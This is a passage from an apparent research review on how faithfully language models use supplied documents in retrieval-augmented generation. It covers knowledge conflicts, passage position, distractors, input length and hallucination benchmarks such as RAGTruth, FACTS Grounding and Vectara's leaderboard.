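| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8% | 49.0% | 7.4% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 4.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 5.7% | 84.1% |

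Claude Opus has a memorization ratio of about 65% with false documents and about 4% with correct ones, so using the first figure would overstate how often it ignores correct documents by a factor of more than ten. When the documents were correct, four of the five models kept their remembered answer less often than they gave one that matched neither the document nor their memory. Opus gave an answer that matched neither 5.7% of the time. Memory therefore explains only part of the failures, even in an experiment designed to expose its influence.

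The difference between the two halves of the table has at least two likely causes. First, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulRAG*, summarise a further ClashEval result that a model is more likely to ignore a document the further it departs from what the model remembers, and correct documents seldom contain far-fetched claims. Second, the right-hand columns contain only questions that the model got wrong from memory, many of which probably concern obscure facts on which its memory was weak.

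Because of this second cause, the 4–7% is probably too low for widely documented facts that have changed since training. A model may have learned the museum's old closing time from hundreds of pages that were correct when it was trained. Its memory of 18:00 would then be as strong as the correct memories in the left-hand columns, even though the notice is now right. The true rate for such facts is probably still lower than the left-hand figures, since a change of an hour is more believable than many of the edits.

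### FaithEval and the three kinds of error

Ming and colleagues released FaithEval in 2024 to test whether models keep to the context they receive, even when it is flawed. It contains 4,992 pairs of questions and contexts, according to *aiXamine* (2025). *HalluLens* (2025) describes three types of context: those that lack the answer, those whose documents support different answers, and those that contradict common knowledge. The first two types account for 3,900 pairs according to *Thomson* (2026), which leaves about a thousand for the third.

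Only the third type of context contradicts what the model remembers. In one item, a planet rotates faster after a meteorite strike, and the context describes research on an invented planet, Tranus-4, whose gravity supposedly grew stronger as a result. The faithful answer is that gravity will become stronger. The first type tests whether the model abstains when the context lacks the answer. For example, a context gives the number of people who drove alone in 2009 but the number of carpoolers only for 2015, and the question asks which group was larger in 2009. *HalluLens* reports that models did especially badly on the contexts that contradict common knowledge, often answering from what they had learned.

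Zhang, Xiang and colleagues tried to find out how a model goes wrong, which a FaithEval score doesn't show. They compared the answers Llama 3.1 8B gave with and without a passage, using edited versions of MuSiQue and SQuAD (a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs), and treated the answer in the edited passage as correct. If the model gave the same wrong answer both times, they called it an over-confidence error. If the answer changed to something that appeared in the passage but was still wrong, they called it an incorrect match. Everything else went into a third group.

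| | MuSiQue, edited | SQuAD, edited |
|---|---|---|
| Over-confidence | 13.6% | 16.4% |
| Incorrect match | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| Other errors | 13.3% | 7.0% |
| All errors | 32.1% | 30.5% |

The percentages are shares of all questions. Among errors alone, 42% on MuSiQue and 54% on SQuAD were answers that the passage did not change. The name "over-confidence" is not fully supported, because nobody measured the model's confidence. A model that recognised the passage as false and gave the true answer would fall into the same group as one that never used the passage.

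With the unedited passages, the same model was wrong on 16% of the MuSiQue questions and 4.8% of the SQuAD questions. Editing the passages doubled the error rate on MuSiQue and multiplied it by about six on SQuAD. The 13.6 points therefore can't describe ordinary use, where all errors together came to only 16 points. The breakdown does show that a model can fail in more than one way. Methods that push a model towards its documents reduced the first kind of error in this study but, on average, increased the second.

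### Newer models

The results so far come from models released by 2024. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) reports tests of 39 open-weight models, which anyone can download. A model that can reason at length before answering counts as two, one with this "thinking" switched on and one with it off. One part of the benchmark asks 791 questions twice, once with the original document and once with a version that contradicts the facts. The prompt tells the model to answer only from the context and to reply "I don't know" if the information is missing.

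The table gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and "I don't know" replies, in that order. An answer is correct if it matches the supplied document. The percentage of wrong answers is 100 minus the other two percentages.

| Model | Original document | Contradictory document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 88.4 / 5.1 / 6.6 | 47.4 / 39.7 / 12.9 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, thinking | 89.6 / 7.1 / 3.3 | 54.2 / 41.7 / 4.1 |
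| Gemma 4 31B | 85.5 / 5.7 / 8.9 | 42.1 / 44.6 / 13.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.4 / 7.2 / 6.5 | 34.5 / 51.7 / 13.8 |

Qwen3.6 with thinking scored 54.2% on the contradictory documents, the highest of the 39 models tested. Newer models evidently still have trouble following a document that conflicts with their memory, even when explicitly told to. The largest model tested has 70 billion parameters, and none is a closed commercial model, so the figures may not apply to the leading products.

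The scores with original documents are inflated because a model can answer some of the questions from memory. Zhang, Peng and colleagues also removed the key information from the same documents. Qwen3.6 still gave an answer 22.4% of the time, and 45.3% of the time with thinking switched on. Some of the answers from the 39 models were correct, which means the models were using memory despite the instruction. In most model families, larger models did this more often.

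How often a model follows a document that contradicts its memory depends heavily on the test material. *When Context Misleads* also told models to answer strictly from the context. Qwen3 32B followed the false context 99% of the time on one dataset, 83.2% on a second whose misleading passages a model had written, and 63% on a third made by swapping answers in Natural Questions passages. The second and third datasets repeat the older contrast between coherent passages and word swaps, and all five models the paper tested followed the coherent passages more often. In the tests by Zhang, Peng and colleagues, Qwen3 32B gave the contradictory document's answer only about 48% of the time.

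### Conflicts that occur with correct documents

These experiments apply most clearly to correct documents when the facts changed after training. Lewis and colleagues' test with world leaders used such facts, and the answers mostly changed with the documents. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues used RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events. Adding documents raised accuracy from 40.7% to 78.7% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 29.2% to 52.2% for Mistral 7B. Some of the documents were irrelevant to their questions, so the remaining errors include failures of both retrieval and generation.

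A model's remembered answer can also be wrong. When Xie and colleagues tested GPT-4 without documents, it answered 48.7% of the PopQA questions incorrectly. In one of their examples, a model's remembered answer is that Martin Ransohoff produced *The Cardinal*, while the passage written to contradict it correctly names Otto Preminger. Some of the "false" evidence in their experiment was therefore true, and a model that followed it answered correctly.

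A company's own rules can cause the same problem. If most shops accept returns for 30 days and one shop allows 14, a document stating that shop's policy is correct but differs from the pattern a model has learned. None of the experiments above directly tests local exceptions like this.

There is also some evidence that models reject false documents and neglect true ones because of the same habit. When Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped answers to the training data, the memorization ratio fell almost to zero, and the model also became better at using correct passages. Its accuracy with unedited passages rose from 32.9% to 40.0% on questions with unfamiliar answers, and from 21.4% to 25.8% on news questions. However, this was a small model from 2021, and its accuracy fell on questions it had already seen in training, where memory had been an advantage.

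### Should a model always follow its documents?

Researchers disagree about what a model should do when a document contradicts its memory. Under strict faithfulness, which FaithEval rewards, the model gives the document's answer regardless of what it remembers. The best argument for this rule is that the operator has chosen the documents and can correct them, whereas nobody can easily inspect or update the model's memory. For example, a museum that changes its hours needs the model to give the new ones immediately. A model that also considers what it learned in training will sometimes give the old hours instead, and this is most likely when the old hours were well known.

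*To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) argues instead for "situated faithfulness", in which a model adjusts its trust in the context based on the evidence there and its confidence in its own knowledge. This is attractive when documents come from the open web, where anyone can publish a false page and a model that repeats it faithfully would misinform the user. In ClashEval, when GPT-4o remembered the correct answer and the document gave a false one, the model switched to the false answer 60.8% of the time.

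How to settle the dispute depends partly on how often the documents are wrong. Let q be the share of conflicts in which the memory is right and the document wrong, and suppose the document is right in the rest. A system that always copied the document's answer would be correct in 1 − q of the conflicts. Claude Opus would be correct in 0.585q + 0.901(1 − q) of them, based on the ClashEval figures. Opus would therefore do better than the copying system only if q were above about 0.14, or one conflict in seven. For GPT-4o, which rejects false documents less often, the threshold is nearly one in four. These thresholds depend on the kinds of errors in the test documents, but they suggest why a rule that suits a company handbook may not suit a web search.

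The other main question is whether models can tell when their memory is the better source, and the tests in *When Context Misleads* give reason to doubt that they can. Without documents, Qwen2.5 14B answered 91.5% of the questions in the swapped-answer dataset correctly. With a misleading passage and a prompt warning that the context might be wrong, it answered 42% correctly. One method from the work on situated faithfulness, which uses the model's confidence to choose between memory and document, raised that to 67%. But on SQuAD, where the documents were correct, the method cut the same model's accuracy from 94.2% to 49.2%. Choosing between sources this badly would do much more harm than good in a system with a reliable document collection.

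*When Context Misleads* proposes that the user's intent should determine whether the model relies on the document or its memory. Someone who asks what a policy says wants the policy's content, while someone who asks whether a claim is true wants the model to use everything it knows. The paper's decoding method shifts the answer towards the document or the memory according to the user's instruction. This suits the common case in which a user names the document, but it is less help with a plain question such as "When does the museum close?", which doesn't specify a source to trust. The operator would have to set the rule for such questions in advance, and for a museum answering from its own notices, strict faithfulness to those notices is the sensible choice.

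## Experiments that vary what surrounds the correct passage

Remembered answers explain only some of the errors models make with correct documents, since many wrong answers match neither the document nor what the model remembers. To look for other causes, researchers leave the correct passage unedited and vary its position, the passages beside it, the length of the input, or the number of passages the model has to combine. The input always contains the answer, so every failure is a generation error.

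### Moving the passage

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, took 2,655 search queries from Natural Questions, each with a Wikipedia paragraph that answers it. They added 9, 19 or 29 distractors, passages that look relevant but don't help answer the question, and moved the correct paragraph from the start of the input towards the end. They counted a response as correct if it contained an accepted answer. For comparison, they asked the questions with no documents and with the correct paragraph alone. The table gives the percentage of correct responses. The last three columns are for inputs with 20 passages.

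| Model | No documents | Correct passage alone | Correct passage 1st of 20 | 10th of 20 | 20th of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.1 | 88.3 | 75.8 | 53.8 | 63.2 |
| Claude 1.3 | 48.3 | 76.1 | 59.9 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| MPT-30B | 31.5 | 81.9 | 53.7 | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 83.4 | 68.6 | 55.3 | 55.0 |

GPT-3.5's accuracy fell 22 points when the passage moved from first place to tenth, to slightly below its accuracy with no documents. On at least 2.3% of the questions, therefore, it could answer from training alone but failed with the correct passage in its input. Some of these failures may be abstentions, because the prompt restricted the model to the search results and the scoring counts an abstention as wrong.

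For two of the four models, adding the other passages lowered accuracy far more than changing the position of the correct one, which is the effect the paper is famous for. Adding the 19 distractors lowered Claude's accuracy by 16 points, even with the correct passage in the best position. Moving that passage to the worst position lowered accuracy by only another four points.

A document's position seems to affect how a model uses it, apart from the document's content. A model might reasonably neglect the middle of a list because search engines put the best result first, so Liu and colleagues shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random. The models still did worst when the correct document was in the middle. Liu and colleagues also replaced the documents with up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and asked for the partner of one identifier. Claude was almost perfect,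 but GPT-3.5 and MPT again did worst when the pair was in the middle. *Found in the Middle* (2024) reports that a model's response depended strongly on whichever document came first, even after the researchers shuffled the documents.

Newer models have mostly overcome this problem for looking up one stated fact. *HELMET* (2024), which tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models favoured text near the end and often did better with the middle than with the start. In *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash found all 26 planted facts wherever they were, even in an input close to the maximum length. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) reports near-perfect extraction at every depth for the same model and for DeepSeek V3.2. But Claude Haiku 4.5 still had the U-shaped curve, and its accuracy on questions that required an inference dropped to nearly 50% in the middle.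 These models date from 2025, so later ones may do better, but a planted fact is probably easier to find than one passage among 19 others on the same subject.

### Distractors and random passages

*The Power of Noise* (2024) used 10,000 questions to measure how much distractors lower accuracy. With the correct passage alone, Llama 2 7B answered 56.4% correctly. Adding one distractor cut this to 42.8%. With 18 distractors, accuracy was 37.8% if the correct passage came right before the question and 18.0% if it was in the middle.

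More surprisingly, the paper found that adding passages picked at random from Wikipedia could improve accuracy. Fourteen of them raised Llama 2's accuracy to 58.6%, and four raised that of MPT, a weaker model, from 21.5% to 29.3%. In one example, the question is who owned the Millennium Falcon before Han Solo, and the correct passage says that Solo won it from Lando Calrissian at cards. The model's answer was "Han Solo" both with that passage alone and with two distractors, but "Lando Calrissian" when the passage followed two unrelated ones, about a novelist and the versions of Android.

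In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced these results with the original set-up and then looked for the cause. The original prompt asked for at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if no document had the answer, and the system cut every response off at 15 tokens. Under these conditions, Llama 3 8B scored 14.6% when given only the correct passage, because 73.6% of its responses were placeholder text. They then used the chat format that the models were trained on, dropped the five-token and "NO-RES" instructions, and allowed 100 tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after these changes.

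| Model | Original prompt, correct passage alone | New prompt, correct passage alone | New prompt, with 14 random passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.9 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.9 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon3 7B | 71.3 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.6 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

With the new prompt, random passages no longer help and do slight harm. *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (2024) had already found no such benefit. In that study, adding five passages to the correct ones made Mistral's answers worse, whether the added passages were close to the question's topic or far from it.

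The rerun also weakens the evidence on distractors. Mazuryk and colleagues repeated the distractor experiment only with the old models and the old prompt, which lowered Llama 2's score by about 20 points even without distractors. The fall from 56% to 38% is therefore a poor guide to how distractors affect a model with a sensible prompt. The losses that Liu and colleagues measured are better evidence, since their models scored 76–88% with the correct passage alone.

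*Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) shows more clearly how a distractor misleads a model. The researchers gave Llama 2 13B an irrelevant passage in place of the correct one, so the model did not have the answer in front of it when it made these errors. Asked who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*, the model correctly named Steve Burton from memory. It answered incorrectly when given a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing Cooper Barrett.

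On Natural Questions, the same model answered 29.6% of questions correctly without documents. With a random passage, it scored between 17.2% and 28.2%, depending on the worked examples in the prompt. The score was lowest when every example had a highly relevant passage. This fits Longpre and colleagues' explanation that models learn to treat the passage as containing the answer.

Yoran and colleagues then checked 240 cases, across three datasets, in which the model's answer was scored right without a passage and wrong with one. They judged 73% of these to be real errors caused by the passage. On Natural Questions, the wrong name appeared in the passage 77% of the time when the passage was a low-ranked search result, but only 37% of the time when it was random. An irrelevant passage can therefore lead a model to replace a correct answer with one that appears nowhere in its input.

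### Length without distraction

Extra passages also make the input longer. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of length separately by putting all the evidence at the start, the question at the end, and filler in between. The tests were school maths problems, multiple-choice questions, programming tasks, and sums in which the model had to add three of 50 listed variables. In a separate run, the model had to copy out the evidence and the question, and only exact copies counted as correct.

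With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, the same number as without filler, but its accuracy on these problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. On the sums, exact copies fell from 100% to 83%, and accuracy fell from 96% to 11%.

The researchers then removed the distraction in stages, again testing Llama on the sums. When they replaced the essays with blank spaces, accuracy fell from 96% to 48%. When they blocked the model from attending to the filler, leaving only the distance between the evidence and the question, accuracy fell from 97% to 47%. Accuracy fell less, from 97% to 77%, when they put the blanks first and the evidence right beside the question.

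Copying in a separate run shows that the model can find the evidence when asked to, but it may not have found it while solving the problem. A further test by Du and colleagues partly addresses this weakness. They had Mistral 7B copy out the evidence and then solve the problem from its own copy, without the filler. For original inputs of about 26,000 tokens, this raised its accuracy on the maths problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. The copied evidence was good enough, so the long input must have caused many of the errors.

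Larger models were less affected. With 30,000 blanks, GPT-4o still got every sum right but lost seven points on the maths problems, while Gemini 2.0 gained six points on maths and lost four on multiple choice. Claude's reported multiple-choice accuracy fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, but the Claude figures deserve little weight. Its results for two other tasks are identical to the last digit, which suggests a copying mistake in the table.

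Many RAG inputs are much shorter than 30,000 tokens. For example, the 20 passages in the position experiment came to about 3,000 tokens for GPT-3.5. With 3,750 blanks, Llama lost 11.5 points on multiple choice but only 0.4 on maths, so the harm depends on the task even at this length.

*GPT-5 vs Other LLMs in Long Short-Context Performance* (2026) reports a similar decline in newer models, including Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5. On a dataset for detecting depression, accuracy dropped to around 50–53% once the input passed about 70,000 tokens. When GPT-5 flagged a case, it was right 95% of the time. The drop in accuracy is weaker evidence about the effect of length, because a longer input in this task also contains more material to weigh.

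### A two-step question with all the evidence in view

Suppose the museum posts a second notice: "Last entry is 45 minutes before closing." A visitor asks how late she can arrive. The system retrieves both notices, and the model has to find the closing time (17:00), find the rule, and subtract, which gives 16:15. Each step can fail with everything in view:

| Answer | Likely failure |
|---|---|
| 17:15 | The model applied the rule to 18:00, the closing time it learned in training. |
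| 15:45 | It applied the rule to the café's closing time, 16:30. |
| 17:00 | It found the closing time and never applied the rule. |
| 16:25 | It found both facts and subtracted wrongly. |
| "The notices don't say." | It found both facts, perhaps, but did not combine them. |

If the model got each of the three steps right 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would answer correctly about 86% of the time, and about one visitor in seven would get a wrong answer.

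Du and colleagues give a real example of the last row. The input states that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1, and that x3 is x2 plus 46. The model correctly answers 146 when the text is short. With 25,000 blanks before the question, it copies all the conditions and concludes that x2 is 100. Three lines later, it writes that it does not have the value of x2, and declines to answer.

Yoran and colleagues examined which step fails when a model splits a question into smaller ones, though again with irrelevant passages in place of correct ones. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the question spells out the steps, 68% of the errors with low-ranked passages were wrong answers to the smaller questions. On StrategyQA, which asks, for example, whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift an adult black rhinoceros, 77% of the errors came from bad smaller questions. This suggests that irrelevant passages can impair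 how a model splits a question as well as how it answers the parts.

Splitting a question does not reliably fix the problem either. Yue and colleagues found that on MuSiQue, splitting raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 16.8% to 24.5% with a budget of 128,000 input tokens, but lowered it from 15.3% to 12.2% with a budget of 16,000. As with their result on 2WikiMultiHopQA, better retrieval may explain part of the gain.

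### Weak reading or unfaithfulness?

All four wrong times in the museum table are unfaithful, because the notices support none of them as the latest time to arrive. But an unfaithful answer doesn't necessarily mean the model disregarded the notice. It may have used the notice and made an ordinary error, such as subtracting 45 minutes wrongly. Making a model rely more on its documents might therefore correct 17:15, but it would not correct 16:25.

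An operator can tell these causes apart by editing the notices and asking again. If she changes the museum's closing time to 15:00, a model that uses the notice but subtracts incorrectly will change its answer from 16:25 to 14:25. A model that still answers 17:15 probably took that answer from memory. A model that used the café's closing time will still answer 15:45, but its answer will change to 14:45 if she then moves the café's closing time from 16:30 to 15:30. Next, she can delete everything except the two sentences needed for the answer. If the error disappears, the surrounding text was causing it. If it remains, she can ask for the closing time and the rule separately. If the model gets both right, it is failing to combine them.

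No model could have learned Liu and colleagues' random identifiers in training, or the values of the variables in Du and colleagues' sums, so memory can't explain those failures, which come from weak reading or weak reasoning. Failures on the search queries are harder to interpret because GPT-3.5 could answer 56% of the queries without any documents. Neither group edited the evidence after a wrong answer, so their results don't fully separate the causes.

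Some of the failures seem to come from too much caution rather than confabulation. Mazuryk and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model to reply "Unsure about answer" if it was not sure. With the correct passage alone, Qwen2.5's accuracy was 76.1% under this prompt and 87.1% under the prompt without that option. The two prompts differ in other ways, but the researchers think the option made the models too cautious. *Not All Needles Are Found* similarly reports that GPT-5 mini systematically failed on facts in the middle and later parts of the text when the prompt warned against making things up and the input filled more than 60% of the model's capacity.

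A model that makes weak use of the correct passage may also answer from memory instead. In the earlier example with made-up scores, the museum's notice corrects the answer only if it raises the score of 17:00 far enough. Placing the notice among 19 similar passages could plausibly shrink its effect so much that the model answers 18:00, even though it answers 17:00 when given the notice alone.

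## Benchmarks that score answers against supplied documents

Benchmarks are designed to measure how often models depart from the supplied documents in ordinary work, such as answering a household question or summarising a report. Experiments with edited or rearranged documents show what can cause these departures, but not how common they are in such work. The benchmark designers fix a set of documents and requests, collect each model's answers, and have people or a judge model check the answers against the documents. Every model receives the same text, so the search step can't explain differences between models. When the task is to summarise an article, the article always contains what the model needs, so every unsupported claim is a generation error.

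### Scoring claims or whole answers

Many checkers first split an answer into atomic claims. In the checker that Yu and colleagues built, a language model does this without seeing the documents, so their wording can't influence how it phrases the claims. Each claim has to make sense on its own and keep any negation, quantity or date from the answer. A judge model then compares each claim with short, overlapping passages from the documents, and afterwards with the full text.

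In the free-trial example, the claim that verified new users can get a seven-day extension depends on three separate sentences, and no short passage contains all three. The judge therefore finds no support for the claim in the first pass and full support in the second.

"The museum closes at 17:00 and is free on Sundays" contains two claims, and the notice supports one. Half the claims pass, but the answer as a whole fails. In longer answers the two ways of scoring drift far apart. If each claim has a probability u of being unsupported, and errors are independent, an answer with n claims is fully supported with probability

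(1 − u)^n

If u is 2% and each answer makes 20 claims, 67% of answers are fully supported. One answer in three contains something the documents don't support, even though 98% of the claims are supported. With 50 claims per answer, only 36% of answers are fully supported. A customer who has to rely on every line of a 20-claim answer needs the 67% figure, though a seller could truthfully advertise the 98%.

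### RAGTruth and its hand-labelled answers

In *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), people marked the exact words in each response that the source did not support. Six models from 2023 did three tasks: answering everyday questions from three retrieved passages, writing overviews of restaurants and bars from structured data and customer reviews, and summarising news. They gave 17,790 responses to 2,965 inputs. Two annotators read each response independently. They agreed on whether it contained a hallucination 91.8% of the time, and on which words were unsupported 78.8% of the time. A third person reviewed the cases where they differed considerably.

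The annotators sorted the marked words into conflicts with the source and baseless additions, and called each one evident or subtle.

| Type | Source | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Most of the 500 injured people went to Kathmandu by road. | The team airlifted them. |
| Subtle conflict | The restaurant is always so crowded that finding a table is a hassle. | The restaurant is in a crowded area. |
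| Evident addition | The restaurant offers takeout. | It offers takeout and delivery. |
| Subtle addition | A reviewer calls the happy hour amazing. | The happy hour runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. |

The distinction between evident and subtle looks imprecise, since invented opening times could mislead a customer at least as badly as an invented delivery service.

*Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a typical embellishment from the corpus. The model answered that sesame milk is made by grinding the seeds to a fine powder and mixing them with water or another liquid, and it cited the second passage. The annotator noted that the method might be correct but that the passages don't directly give it. A reader who trusted the citation would believe that the second passage described the method.

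Niu and colleagues counted additions that the documents don't support as hallucinations, and gave an extra label to those that might be true. In the question-answering task, 29% of the spans marked as hallucinations have this label, compared with 13.5% across all tasks. Accepting true additions would therefore noticeably lower the error rate for the same answers.

The table gives the percentage of responses with at least one marked span, worked out from the published counts.

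| Model | Questions | Business overviews | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5 | 28 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8 | 26 | 6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 32 | 84 | 22 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 95 | 31 |
| Llama 2 7B | 52 | 86 | 46 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 93 | 65 |
| All six | 29 | 69 | 30 |

Baseless additions were much more common than conflicts in this corpus, especially in answers to questions. The experiments on knowledge conflicts concentrate on contradictions, so they leave out the more common fault. Additions tend to come near the end of answers and news summaries, and longer responses contain more marked words.

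The errors also cluster in certain answers. Llama 2 7B's 989 answers to questions contain 1,010 marked spans. If these spans were distributed at random, about 64% of the answers would contain at least one, but only 52% do. The formula above therefore somewhat overstates how many answers fail at a given claim-level rate.

The high rates for business overviews depend partly on how the annotators treated empty fields in the data. An empty field means that nobody knows whether the restaurant has, say, Wi-Fi. Models often wrote that it didn't, and the annotators counted this as a baseless addition. Such cases make up 59% of GPT-4's marked spans in this task but only 18% of GPT-3.5's. The two models have similar totals when these cases are included, 354 for GPT-4 and 384 for GPT-3.5, but excluding them leaves GPT-4 with 145, less than half of GPT-3.5's 315.

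The question-answering figures also combine cases where the passages contained the answer with cases where they didn't. Niu and colleagues instructed models to say so if the passages lacked the answer, but they don't report separate rates for passages that contained it. Some of the 29% may therefore be answers that a model should have declined to give. This problem doesn't affect the news summaries, where the two best models still went wrong in 6% and 8% of responses.

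Newer models do better on the same questions. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, selected inputs on which at least one of the six older models had hallucinated. Their judge model, OpenAI's o3-mini, found unsupported content in one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 139 answers, seven of GPT-4o's, 13 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 17 of Llama 3.1 8B's. A model's rate also depends on the documents and the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on fewer than 1% of these inputs, but on 18 (25%) of 72 news articles chosen because automatic detectors disagreed about them.

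RAGTruth is still in use. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests a detector on it and on a set of questions about car manuals. But RAGTruth's labels miss many errors. In an earlier project, RAGTruth++, annotators rechecked 408 of the responses, and the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues rechecked 2,675 responses and report 1.68 times as many hallucinations as the original labels. Part of the tenfold rise in RAGTruth++ could come from a stricter standard, or from marking several short spans where the first annotators marked one long one. Even so, the rates in the table above are probably too low.

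### FACTS Grounding

RAGTruth's contexts average 381 words, but companies often need answers from much longer documents. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version of FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark with documents of up to 32,000 tokens from fields such as finance, medicine and law. People wrote a request for each document and an instruction to use only that document. In one request, a user who has seen New York's skyscrapers asks how window-washing robots work and what they mean for human window washers. The writers avoided requests that require expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning, so hard reasoning should explain few of the failures, unlike in the experiments with two-step questions.

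The scoring has two stages. First, two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each decide whether the document and the request support every claim that needs support. A single unsupported claim fails the response. Then the same two models decide whether the response properly addresses the request. Without this second stage, a model could score well by saying almost nothing. For example, a model asked why a company's revenue fell could reply "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", which is faithful to the document but doesn't explain the fall. The final score is the percentage of responses that pass both stages, averaged over the two judges.

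The table shows eight of the 15 models tested in December 2025. The last two columns come from companion benchmarks, one on answering from memory and one on answering with a search engine.

| Model | Grounding | Memory | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
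| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 51.5 | 64.6 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 |

Between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the memory score rose by 13 points and the search score by 20, but the grounding score fell by five. If these judges are right, a newer model can know more and search better than its predecessor but keep to a supplied document less well.

The scores don't show that models with more knowledge add more to what the documents say. Across all 15 models, the correlation between memory and grounding scores is about 0.3, which is weakly positive and, with so few models, could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost the same memory score, but their grounding scores differ by eight points.

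Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures include evasive responses and faithful ones that the judges failed by mistake, so its score of 74.2 does not mean that 25.8% of its responses were unfaithful. The table shows results from late 2025, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer models since.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara has run a public leaderboard since 2023 for which each model summarises a set of articles. Vectara's own detector, HHEM, gives every summary a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Vectara sells RAG software, including a hallucination detector and a tool that corrects hallucinations, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious and in its detector looking reliable. It keeps the current articles private, which stops developers from training on them but also makes the results hard for outsiders to check.

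The original test used about 1,000 articles from sources such as the BBC, CNN and Wikipedia. Their median length was about 217 words, according to Tamber and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara. The leading models eventually had similar scores. The replacement has 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and finance, and about half of them are complex. One is a passage from an electronics manual on the pins that set a device's boot order. Under the prompt, models must not infer anything or use their own knowledge, and must keep the summary to no more than 20% of the article's length.

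Vectara published the first results just after the release of Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%, with models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM close behind. Gemini 3 Pro's was 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for complex articles than for simple ones, and tended to rise with article length. They were also much higher than on the old test, but Vectara had made the test harder, so the comparison can't show whether models got worse.

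The leaderboard leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports them separately. A model could therefore improve its position by declining the hardest articles, so the published top 25 includes only models that summarised at least 95% of the articles. The detector's single score also doesn't separate true additions from false ones, so a summary that correctly adds a politician's party counts the same as one that invents a quotation.

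### Do reasoning models do worse?

Vectara points out that many of the models with high rates are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Other benchmarks show this pattern less consistently. On FACTS Grounding, OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini scored 36.2 and 29.3, below the same company's GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. But two other reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were among the top three. In the tests by Tamber and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest overall rate of the 12 models, at 7.6%, and o3-mini had a lower rate than GPT-4o (12.5% against 15.9%).

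GPT-5 did well on FACTS Grounding and poorly on Vectara's test, so scores must depend heavily on the task and the judge. In Vectara's test, models must write a short summary without making inferences, which may penalise a model that draws conclusions from what it reads. In FACTS Grounding, models write long responses, and those that leave out too much fail.

The models in all these comparisons differ in size, training and much else. Zhang, Peng and colleagues provide better evidence because they ran the same model with and without its thinking mode. Thinking made little difference to Qwen3.6 27B's accuracy when the supplied text contained the answer, but it doubled how often the model answered when the key information was missing. In a longer response, answering without support more often could plausibly lead to more embellishment.

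### How often judges agree with people

Both leaderboards use automatic judges, so their scores are reliable only as far as those judges agree with careful human readers. FaithBench, a human-labelled dataset from 2025, tests this agreement on difficult cases. It contains 75 articles from Vectara's old collection, each with summaries by ten models. Its makers chose articles on which automatic detectors disagreed most. The annotators labelled unsupported content "unwanted" if it was contradictory or baseless, "benign" if it was missing from the article but supported by general knowledge, and "questionable" if they couldn't decide.

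By majority label, 396 of the 750 summaries had unwanted content, 84 had at worst benign additions, 67 were questionable and 203 were clean. The hallucination rate is 53% if only unwanted content counts, and 73% if benign and questionable content count too. Neither figure is typical of ordinary articles, because of how the makers chose the articles.

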